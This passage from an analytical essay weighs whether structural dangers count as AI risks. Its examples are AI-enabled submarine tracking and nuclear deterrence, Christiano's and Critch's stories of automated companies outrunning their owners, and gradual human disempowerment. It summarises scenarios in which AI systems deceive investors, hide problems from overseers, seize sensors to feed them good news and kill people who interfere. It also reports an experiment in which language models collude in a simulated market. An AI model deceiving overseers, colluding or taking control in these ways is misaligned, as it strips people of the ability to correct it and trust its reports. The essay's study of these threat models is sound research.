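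Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He argues that the obstacle has always been expense and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the enemy still pays $1 million per missile, the defender has the advantage. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

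The argument about cost is speculative. Pimpale supports it partly with a score that places aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate, but the score doesn't measure savings. His hope of spotting submarines from space also conflicts with Sanchez's findings. He is more convincing about speed. Stefanick expects sensors to improve in parallel on both sides, which would not hold if one side gained a large lead. Defences also change slowly. *Columbia*, the first of a new class of American missile submarines, formally began construction in 2020 and should be finished in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Winter-Levy thought the danger would depend on whether AI advanced faster than the threatened states could adapt, though he expected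 politics and bureaucracy to slow the attacker down too.

A successful disarming strike therefore looks unlikely for the next decade or two, unless one state gains a very large lead. But a state only has to fear such a strike for this path to lead to war, and there is some evidence that states do. Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University who reported that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers. They also cite a 2024 report from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which proposed putting US missiles on trucks because AI and better sensors might reveal where US submarines are. There is less evidence that such fears have changed how states would fight. American officials say that China may be moving towards launch on warning, but Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the early-warning systems this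 requires.

A state would also have difficulty reassuring its rivals. They would see it covering the ocean in sensors, but they might not notice if it got better at analyzing data it already had, so they could not rule out such a breakthrough.

### A "non-AI" risk, an AI risk or a risk factor

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists this scenario among its "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same mechanism but calls it "an underrepresented catastrophic AI risk". The two essays differ only over whether to name a risk after the last step toward the catastrophe or an earlier one.

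The philosopher Toby Ord offered a third term in *The Precipice* (2020). An *existential risk*, for Ord, is a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. An *existential risk factor* raises the chance of such a catastrophe without being one itself, much as high blood pressure makes a stroke likelier. Ord measured a factor's contribution by how much the total risk would fall if the factor were as low as it could be:

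contribution = P(catastrophe | factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe | factor at its lowest level)

His main example was war between great powers. He guessed that removing the prospect of such a war would eliminate about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. Since he put the total risk at one in six, that tenth came to more than one percentage point. He put the existential risk from nuclear war itself at only about one in a thousand, because he thought humanity would probably survive it.

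In these terms, AI-assisted tracking is a risk factor for nuclear war. The term is useful because anyone who listed "nuclear war" and "AI-caused nuclear war" as separate dangers and added them together would count some wars twice. Ord called the opposite of a risk factor, which lowers risk, a *security factor*. If Stefanick is right about coastal sensors, the same technology could be a security factor for Russian and Chinese submarines.

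Calling something a "risk factor" does not settle who or what is to blame. The lack of a treaty on tracking, poor communication between governments and hostility between them are also risk factors for nuclear war. People who call the danger an AI risk will point to a different factor from people who call it a governance failure. Comparing the sizes of the two contributions with Ord's measure can fail to settle which label is right, as a worked example shows.

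### The arithmetic of overlapping causes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without the new tracking capability, the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year. If a state has the capability but a verified agreement limits its use, the chance stays at 0.5 per cent. If it has the capability without such an agreement, the chance rises to 1 per cent.

| New capability | Verified agreement | Chance of war per year | Chance of war within 50 years |
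|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | 0.5% | 22% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5% | 22% |
| Yes | No | 1% | 39% |

The world in the last row has an extra half a percentage point of risk each year. Either removing the capability or reaching an agreement would eliminate all of it. By Ord's measure, the capability and the lack of an agreement therefore each contribute 100 per cent of the increase. The total is 200 per cent, as it was for the hidden flaw and the commercial pressure to release early.

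The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained such totals in his 1976 article "Causes". He pictured each way of getting a disease as a pie. The slices are *component causes*, and the disease occurs when every slice of some pie is present. Taking away any one slice prevents all the cases that pie would have caused. The standard example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body cannot process phenylalanine, a substance found in most protein. An affected child who eats a normal diet suffers brain damage, but one who follows a special diet from birth largely escapes it. The damage is therefore entirely due to genes and also entirely due to diet.

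The invented example has two pies. One contains the older causes of nuclear war and produces a war in 0.5 per cent of years. The other contains the tracking capability, the lack of an agreement and a serious crisis, and produces a war in another 0.5 per cent. Each of its three slices accounts for the whole increase, so their shares add up to 300 per cent. A more detailed description would have more slices and a higher total. The shares have no fixed total because each measures only how much risk would disappear if one condition changed and everything else stayed the same.

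The shares also depend on which alternative is used for comparison, even if the AI stays the same. If inspectors could enforce only half of the agreement, it would lower the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. The capability would still account for 100 per cent of the increase, but the lack of this weaker agreement would account for only 50 per cent.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, makes the shares add up to 100 per cent. It averages what each cause adds over all the possible orders in which the causes could arrive. In the original example it gives the capability and the lack of an agreement 50 per cent each, and with the weaker agreement it gives them 75 and 25 per cent. But these figures depend on the choice of rule, and someone who preferred another rule would not be making a mistake about nuclear war. The question "What fraction of this is AI risk?"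 therefore has no single answer, which supports Clarke and Whittlestone's advice to compare remedies instead.

### The railway timetables of July 1914

The railways that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used as an illustration are a real case of this kind, and historians have argued about them for decades. In *War by Timetable* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor argued that none of the great powers had planned a general war in 1914 and that their mobilisation timetables trapped them in one. Russia's foreign minister wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, but the generals objected that a partial mobilisation would wreck the full one, and the tsar ordered full mobilisation on 30 July. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war and wanted to send the whole German army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it was impossible to improvise such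 a movement.

Other historians doubt that the railways left leaders no choice. According to Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), the general in charge of Germany's military railways later wrote a book to show that he could have moved four of the seven armies east within two weeks. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders wanted to expand and knowingly risked a general war to do so. Marc Trachtenberg argued in "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (1990) that statesmen understood that mobilising meant war and chose to mobilise. He rejected the idea that they lost control to their generals' schedules.

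Rothman's model removes part of this disagreement, because the timetables and the decisions can both be parts of the same sufficient cause. Proof that leaders made choices therefore does not show that the railways played no role. The remaining question is whether the war would have happened without those timetables. If Fischer is right about German aims, slower trains might have changed only its date.

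The closest parallel with AI may be Russia's railways before the First World War. With French loans, Russia was building lines that would bring its army to the German border faster, and German generals feared that by about 1917 their war plan would no longer work. Some concluded that it was better to fight soon, even though Russia had not yet built most of the new track. Pimpale expects AI to have a similar effect, since states that expect their deterrent to weaken have reason to build more weapons and shorten their decision times well before any rival could disarm them.

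### The four tests

The proximate cause of the imagined war is a leader's order to launch, or the warheads themselves, so by this test the case is not an AI risk. The but-for test counts the capability, the missing agreement and the crisis equally as causes, but it works only for the risk of war, not for any particular war. In the invented example, half of all wars would have happened anyway, and nobody could tell afterwards whether a given war was one of them. The investigators in Tempe, by contrast, could simulate the crash with the factory brakes switched on.

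By the norm test, the cause is whoever fired first, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and most people regard doing so as monstrous. That may be the more frightened and defensive of the two governments. Looking for an enemy's submarines, by contrast, is ordinary military work. Winter-Levy noted that American policy has long aimed to hold an enemy's nuclear forces at risk to limit the damage they could do. Officials who accept that policy would regard better tracking as a success. Failing to negotiate is also normal, although Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a written norm that obliges members to pursue talks in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are bound by it and so resemble Barry, who was supposed to water the plant. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

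The remedy test has no obvious winner, because the possible remedies lie with different people and fail in different ways.

### Comparing the remedies

A state could limit the capability on its own, quickly and without a treaty. Stefanick quotes a specialist on China's navy who suggests that the United States might restrict its operations against Chinese missile submarines and accept a smaller advantage in a conventional war. But the state's military would have to give up something it regards as protection, and the limit would be hard to prove to the other side.

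Arms control could bind both sides. The best precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says the superpowers agreed to leave themselves vulnerable because each had recognised that missile defences could upset the balance that discouraged a first strike. Pimpale suggests caps on satellite networks, interceptors and the computing power that states use for military research. He doubts that the leading state would sign, because only its rival would gain. But the leader also has an interest in avoiding a war, since both sides in the invented example live with the extra risk. Verification is a more serious obstacle. Inspectors can count satellites and interceptors, but they cannot easily see what software a state uses to analyse the images it already has. An agreement on hardware therefore looks feasible enough that failing to reach one would count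 as a governance failure, but an agreement on image analysis may not. The political climate is poor for either. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) observe in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the arms control agreements of past decades have collapsed, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

A threatened state can protect its nuclear forces without needing other states to agree. Decoys and netting are cheap, and they work even for a state that is far behind in AI. But new submarines take a decade to build, and a rival may read any expansion of the state's forces as preparation for an attack. Quieter submarines also give leaders more time to think in a crisis, while a policy of launching on warning gives them less.

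Crisis communication costs even less, and Lalwani included it among the measures worth taking however fast AI develops. A direct line between leaders, such as the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, can help expose a false alarm or explain a troop movement, though it cannot make submarines harder to find. Governments have given more attention to keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions, a principle that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in Lima in November 2024. That principle guards against a machine launching missiles by mistake, but in this scenario humans are already making the decision.

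## Automated companies that outrun their owners: misalignment or failed coordination

In the nuclear scenario, people do the killing and AI stays in the background. In two widely read stories about a future economy, AI systems run the companies and do the work, and people end up powerless or dead after delegating one task after another to software that did it better. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote the first story in 2019, and Andrew Critch, a mathematician, wrote the second in 2021. In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano argued that the AI systems in the story had failed their owners, while Critch argued that the owners had failed to agree with one another to slow down.

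### Optimising what people can measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins with the claim that trial and error works best for goals that someone can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that succeed, but working out whether Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants requires somebody to understand the question. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

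Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens this gap. At first, people choose to have AI systems pursue *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as profit for companies or the number of complaints for police forces. The proxies are useful for a while, but eventually the easiest way to improve the number no longer serves the original purpose. Companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces suppress complaints. Investors still own their shares on paper, but their advisers deceive them about what their money achieves.

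People can correct these problems at first by choosing better proxies and banning particular abuses. As the economy becomes more complex, the corrections become too difficult for people to work out, so they delegate those to new systems as well. These systems also optimise something measurable, so the same problem returns at a higher level. Regulation also fails between countries. Some states try to slow down, but they quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily.

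In Christiano's story, there is never a point when everyone recognises that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Human influence over the future shrinks until little is left. Christiano offered this as a picture of what happens if nobody solves alignment, so he treated it as a story about misalignment from the start, although it also contains a good deal of failed regulation.

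### The production web

Critch's story appears in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors and none is in charge. The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and rival technology firms turn it into software for managers.

| What happens | What people choose or fail to do |
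|---|---|
| The software learns to recommend more profitable decisions and even to settle conflicts between employees | Managers let it run their staff directly |
| Automated companies work faster and negotiate better, so the others fall behind | Owners automate more jobs to keep up, sometimes including the chief executive's |
| Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and robotics trade with each other until they need nothing from anyone else | The companies replace almost all their workers, with generous retirement packages |
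| Banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies | Regulators lose the paper trail and find no other way to audit the companies |
| Goods become cheap and plentiful, and directors can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them | Courts find no harm, because competition law looks mainly at whether consumers are worse off |
| The companies stop needing to please people | People try to stop them, but the factories are well defended and supply basic needs |

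In the end, the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The choices in the first three rows are delegations, the next two rows describe failures of regulation, and by the last row people have no effective choice left. Each delegation is easy to believe because refusing it would immediately lose a company business, but the whole sequence is harder to believe. A reviewer of Critch's post objected that nearly all its scenarios assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can rebel.

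### An outcome that does not depend on who does what

Critch told several versions of the story, all ending in extinction. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and the stricter countries either follow or lose importance. A faster version starts with software that brokers deals in a new digital currency, and little more than a year later factories are spreading across the Earth.

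He called what they have in common a *robust agent-agnostic process*. A process is robust if it keeps going when someone disturbs part of it, and agent-agnostic if it does not matter much who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep walking and that friend catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

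Critch thought that such a process usually depends on a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the production web, the loop is competition. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to companies that don't, so the economy keeps automating no matter what any one company decides. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept, explained that roles in a market, such as producer and consumer, account for these outcomes better than the behaviour of particular firms. To predict the outcome, one would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

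Every company in the web therefore has a backup, like Assassin in the poisoning story. The control loop also explains how Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche stays possible, since competition restores the slope whenever someone makes it less steep. Shah and colleagues' definition of a structural risk considers changes to one system at a time, so the production web meets it even if aligning every company's AI at once would have prevented the disaster. Christiano and Critch argued about whether it would have.

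Critch accepted that one could also say that many agents destroyed humanity together and that none was primarily responsible. He compared this account and his own to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels. Someone who thinks about the agents will try to give each a strong preference for human survival, while someone who thinks about the process will try to reduce competitive pressure. Critch considered both efforts worthwhile.

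### Why owners with loyal AI would let it happen

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, was puzzled that Critch presented his story as a distinct kind of failure. She thought it showed ordinary misalignment, because the management software did not serve its users' goals. Christiano developed the objection. Critch had written that each company in the web was, loosely speaking, "maximizing production", and Christiano asked why any company would do so if its AI pursued its shareholders' interests. He argued that a loyal AI would also automate the company, trade with other automated companies and produce efficiently, but it would use the proceeds for the shareholders and tell the board what was happening. If oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as other machines worked to secure electricity.

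He added that Critch's reasoning seemed to apply equally to people. Competition already makes people produce and save a great deal, yet most of what they make eventually turns into things people want. Critch agreed that it applied to human trade, and replied that humanity was already on a slippery slope, since many people feel their employers use them for purposes unconnected with their own values.

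Critch's best answer was a more detailed account of an automated chief executive. At first it meets regularly with the directors, who correct it when its plans depart from what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to hold fewer of them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all boards keep holding the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind. Critch mentioned competition law as one reason the boards might not reach an agreement. In this account, the AI obeys its instructions throughout, and the disaster comes from the boards' failure to bargain with each other.

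In the same comment, Critch argued that alignment comes in degrees. He illustrated this with 0.9999, which becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times, whereas 1 stays at 1. Small departures from perfect alignment could therefore add up to a complete loss of human values. This holds only if the errors compound and nobody corrects them along the way. Critch acknowledged that a system close enough to perfect alignment might correct itself, but doubted this would happen often.

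### How much it costs to keep people in the economy

Much of the disagreement was about the size of a cost. Christiano thought that competition would squeeze out human purposes extremely slowly. Suppose that people in general save and reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one owner saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on a good life. If wealth grows in proportion to the share saved, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the owner's share of it will have changed by a factor of

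10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The owner loses about a third of their relative position, though Christiano roughly estimated a half. He noted that taxes already move much more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little.

The result is very different if keeping people involved takes time instead of money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that waiting for the board halves a company's growth rate. When its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, the company will have grown only 100-fold, so it will be a hundredth of its former size relative to them. Critch's automated chief executive faces this kind of delay. Christiano could reply that a trustworthy system would not need to wait for the board, so better alignment would remove most of the delay. That reply works if owners can state in advance what they want, but less well if they need to see what is happening and discuss it before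 they know.

Critch also described another mechanism. When two cultures compete, a faction within one of them may care only about efficiency and help its side pull ahead, and the other side copies it. The two factions then cooperate easily because they share a simple aim, while the cultures around them fail to agree on anything as complicated as human values. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He pointed out that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose money, so competition would eliminate companies that helped production in general at their own expense. Critch suggested that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less. But companies of every kind can profit from such deals, so this doesn't explain why the deals would favour companies that have stopped caring about people.

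Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from advanced AI, expected good alignment to help governments coordinate well enough to block Critch's scenarios. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman argued that honest AI advisers would warn leaders if unregulated automation was going to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. He accepted that the balance could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until it caused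 human extinction this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power.

Another participant in the thread described a war between states whose AI systems sincerely tried to serve them. The leaders overestimate how well the systems understand strategy. The systems recommend threats that will trigger automatically, both sides adopt them, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman thought that an AI trusted with such decisions would at least be able to forecast the danger. The participant replied that leaders might trust a system in strategy because it had done well in other fields, especially if they were rushed. This is a more convincing case of disaster without misalignment than the production web, because it requires leaders to misjudge their systems' competence, whereas the production web requires loyal systems never to report a gradual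 betrayal.

### Changing alignment and coordination separately

In the production web, people die because they lose food, water or air to companies that AI systems run, so the proximate-cause test counts it as an AI risk, unlike the nuclear war. By the but-for test, no single company caused the deaths, but all of them together did, and so did the absence of a rule that bound them all. The result of the norm test depends on who is right about the chief executive. If Christiano is right, the AI systems broke the most basic norm of employment by disregarding their owners' interests. If Critch is right, there may be no violation, since directors are supposed to keep their companies competitive and judges are supposed to apply existing law.

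The exchange suggests a thought experiment for the remedy test, in which we improve coordination while holding alignment fixed, then do the reverse, and see whether the disaster still happens in each case.

| | Coordination stays poor | Coordination improves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment stays poor** | Disaster in both stories | Rules may only delay the disaster, but an agreement to stop could prevent it |
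| **Alignment improves** | Christiano expects no disaster, but Critch thinks that competition could still cause one | No disaster |

Better alignment would prevent most of the harm in Christiano's 2019 story. Honest advisers would tell investors that their money was achieving nothing, and an AI that truly served the police would not hide crimes from them. Better coordination would help with one part of the story, because a state could slow down without falling behind. States would then have more time, but they would still have to know what to fix, and Christiano expected even popular reform movements to be poorly directed.

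A week after Critch's post, Christiano published a story that comes close to running this half of the experiment. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), society handles AI better than he actually expected, but alignment also proves harder than he expected. People catch early frauds and penalise the systems responsible. They check the auditors and install more cameras, and states sign treaties against the worst abuses. These protections eventually become too complicated for anyone to understand, and the AI systems that maintain them aim only to ensure that nobody ever reports a problem. In the end, machines seize the sensors, feed them good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

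Even in this story, coordination could have prevented the disaster. At one stage, people still understand enough to shut everything down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. An agreement between the United States and China to stop would have been enough. Coordination fails in the story when it tries to regulate automation without stopping it.

Christiano's case about the production web is stronger for the story as Critch first wrote it. Critch said the companies' true objectives were opaque products of their training, and in the thread he accepted that they were "imperfectly aligned". With the later account of the chief executive, the test doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI does what its owners would want on reflection, it could hardly knowingly help to kill them, so better alignment prevents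 the disaster almost by definition. But the disaster can still happen if "aligned" means following the instructions owners give under pressure.

The test also assumes that alignment and coordination can change independently. Shulman's advisers improve coordination by being honest. He also said that competitive pressure was the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, so an agreement that reduced the pressure would also improve the alignment of the systems in use. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on structural risk, thought that removing either failure would make such a story much less plausible. If so, both changes pass the test, and the shares of blame add up to more than 100 per cent, as they did for the tracking technology and the missing treaty.

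Another problem is that AI systems loyal to their owners may harm other people. On Christiano's argument, shareholders' AI systems would prevent extinction because shareholders need oxygen as much as anyone else does, but the same systems might help companies mislead customers or lobby against taxes. People who own no shares would have to rely on laws and elections for protection. Critch's post quotes an example from the researcher Katja Grace in which a man called Bob accepts a bargain that gives him a thriving business and leaves the long-term future to AI systems with strange values. Bob misused the technology, the AI was misaligned, and legislators may have blundered in leaving the decision to him. Better alignment with the owner is not enough to prevent harms to people outside the bargain, and "governance failure" is the more natural name for those harms.

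### What researchers should work on

Critch and Christiano cared about the cause because each wanted to influence what younger researchers studied. Critch argued that technology companies already have strong reasons to make their products do what the companies want, so one more researcher would achieve more by studying how groups of people and AI systems could bargain. He recommended work on learning in systems with many agents, on combining different people's preferences fairly, and on making systems transparent to each other. He gave smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically, as a modest example of a technical invention that had already changed how people cooperate.

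Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's own story try to control their systems and fail, and that this is a reason to work on control. He doubted the value of most of the technical work on cooperation that Critch favoured, and thought improving coordination among existing people and institutions was generally more useful. Shulman argued that aligned systems could later help design methods of cooperation for other AI systems, but that people have to coordinate with each other earlier, while they are still developing the technology. Kosoy also thought researchers could probably leave much of the design of cooperative AI to aligned systems, though she wanted more research on the question.

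The positions were closer than the argument suggests. Critch said he did not want existing alignment researchers to change fields, and proposed encouraging people to work on both problems. Shah favoured alignment for technical researchers but thought that a person's own interests mattered more. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk from failed alignment at about 10 per cent and said that AI posed other risks too. He guessed that very successful work might cut the 10 per cent to 5, and that one additional researcher could easily achieve a thousandth of that reduction. He considered the resulting one-in-20,000 chance of preventing catastrophe worthwhile. The same calculation for bargaining research would need an estimate of how much it could reduce the danger, which nobody in the thread offered.

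A third option is to regulate automated companies directly. Governments could require them to keep records that people can audit, limit how much of a company its owners may automate, or make the owners liable for harm to third parties. Such rules would help under either diagnosis, because they could slow the competition between boards and expose a disloyal chief executive. The rules would have to come early, since the regulators in Critch's story lose the information they need well before anyone is harmed. They would also need international support, because a country with looser rules could attract the companies, as Arizona attracted Uber's test cars.

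### Later work on many interacting systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which AI systems with the same goals fail to work together; conflict between systems with different goals; and collusion, in which systems cooperate although people want them to compete. Critch's boards are in a conflict none of them wants, while his efficiency-minded factions collude. Preventing one of these problems can make another worse, since systems better at reaching agreements may also be better at fixing prices.

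Miscoordination is the easiest to observe at present. According to the newsletter article *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Mert Cemri and colleagues studied how teams of language models fail and grouped the failures under specification, coordination and checking the finished task. These models normally work on the same job for the same user, so their failures show that models with a shared goal can still cooperate badly, but provide little evidence about companies with opposing interests.

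Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that one unusual input can make many similar agents fail in the same way at the same time. To a person supervising them, this looks like several independent checks that agree. The danger would weaken Shulman's argument about honest advisers, because governments whose advisers came from one or two AI models could receive the same mistaken reassurance even if every adviser was trying to tell the truth.

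Others doubt that loyal systems would be enough, even if they were competent. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) expects researchers to succeed in making AI that follows the intentions of particular people, but warns about what could happen once many people control superhuman systems like this. Its conclusion, reached after discussion with readers, is that humanity could probably survive if only a handful of such systems existed, under a few governments. Keeping the number that small would again be a coordination problem.

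*Institutional AI* (2026) reports an experiment that resembles half of the test. Language models ran competing firms in a simulated market, where they could raise profits by agreeing to restrict output. Instructions that forbade collusion did not reliably reduce it. When the experimenters added an institution that monitored the firms and penalised evidence of collusion, severe collusion fell from half of the runs to about 6 per cent. The models were the same, so the improvement came from the institution. But a sentence in a model's instructions is a weak substitute for real alignment. The experimenters also knew in advance which harm to look for, whereas the regulators in Christiano's and Critch's stories no longer know what the companies are doing.

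## Gradual disempowerment: a distinct AI risk, a power grab or ordinary capitalism

In Critch's scenario, owners lose control of their automated companies because they cannot agree to slow down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from companies to culture and the state. It describes a future in which people slowly lose influence over all three, although no AI system seizes power and nobody plans the result. David Krueger, one of the co-authors, had earlier classed most existential risk from AI as structural.

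Several critics accept much of the argument for gradual disempowerment but classify the risk differently. One thinks the convincing versions are about misaligned AI or a few people gaining too much power. Others see the risk as self-interested organisations using an ordinary technology, or simply as capitalism.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because the systems cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

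In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee without the farmers, shippers and baristas having to care about them, because those workers want wages and the customer has earned some too.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and grant them rights. Even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, as an example of governments that need their citizens less. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax have less influence over it. In culture, destructive ideologies have often spread, but the harm they do is limited because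 an ideology that ruins its followers eventually has too few left to sustain it.

AI could remove the need for people in the economy, the state and culture. Companies automate to keep up with their rivals, as in Critch's production web. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that machines will soon have, which makes them more dependent on the machines. If AI does most of the work, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits, and automated security forces won't refuse orders. An ideology that AI systems write, spread and act on could outlast the people it harms.

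*Gradual Disempowerment* uses "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023, as an early example from culture. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

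"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two possible outcomes, one mild and one severe. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but make a shrinking share of the decisions. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and markets stop supplying what people need to live. The paper says this could plausibly end in extinction.

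Suppose a government tries to correct a failing economy by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income to replace lost wages. This moves the danger from the economy to the state, because citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The companies can also spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. "Gradual Disempowerment" therefore argues that losses of human influence in one system will speed up losses in the others.

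### Why its authors call it an AI risk

Kulveit and colleagues attribute the outcome to individuals and institutions that follow their local incentives. It requires no sudden leap in AI's abilities and no scheming by AI systems. The incentives to cut costs and beat rivals are old, but their account adds a new element, a machine that can do almost any job more competitively than a person. They call the risk existential because the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this condition more exactly, requiring that people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of regaining it. A society that handed its budget to software but could take it back would not meet the condition.

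"Gradual Disempowerment" also claims that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. A thousand companies could each tell a loyal AI to raise profits, and each AI could do so by replacing the staff. No one would have told any of them to preserve the wages that customers use to buy the companies' products. The paper applies "alignment" to institutions as well as software, so by its definition an economy can be misaligned while every program in it does what its owner asked.

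Other researchers have adopted the classification. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a chain from generally capable AI, through the displacement of human labour, to a loss of autonomy that no single agent causes. The chain begins with AI because the analysis does, but a labour economist could start one link earlier, with managers under pressure to cut costs.

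There is little direct evidence of gradual disempowerment yet. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how individuals use language models. It counts deference to an AI only if it leaves someone with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. The study connects this to the larger scenario by arguing that if teams of people and AI produce work that no longer reflects human values, and still outcompete people working alone, important work will drift away from those values. Overreliance by individual users would make the first of those conditions more believable, but it wouldn't show that institutions had stopped needing people.

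### Misalignment, or power in a few hands

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, makes the most detailed case against a separate category. The author argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a useful way to look at these two known dangers but adds no important third one. Clarke and Whittlestone had earlier made a similar point about structural risk in general.

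The disagreement is clearest in economics. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will lose economic influence because they will lose their wages. The critic replies that this income will go instead to the owners of capital, who are also people. Each side is partly right, as a hypothetical economy of 100 people shows. Ten of them own all the capital, and all 100 earn equal wages. AI then makes the economy ten times larger and eliminates wages.

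| | Before AI | After AI, no redistribution | After AI, with a 20% tax shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of the ten owners | 46 | 1,000 | 820 |
| Income of the other ninety | 54 | 0 | 180 |
| Income of AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

People receive all the income in every column, as the critic says. With the tax, each of the ninety is more than three times as rich as before. But their whole income now depends on a tax they have no economic power to defend, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

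For people as a whole to lose out, AI systems would have to own a large share of the economy or manage it against the owners' wishes. The critic doubts that AI systems would own that much, because competition doesn't require it. An owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could make more systems so easily that wages might fall to the cost of the computing power, and governments could tax whatever was left. In the second case, where AI systems manage property against the owners' wishes, the systems are misaligned.

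Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this reply. They cite an argument that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth, because England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost ground to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows that one group can displace another and is little evidence about a transfer of power to machines.

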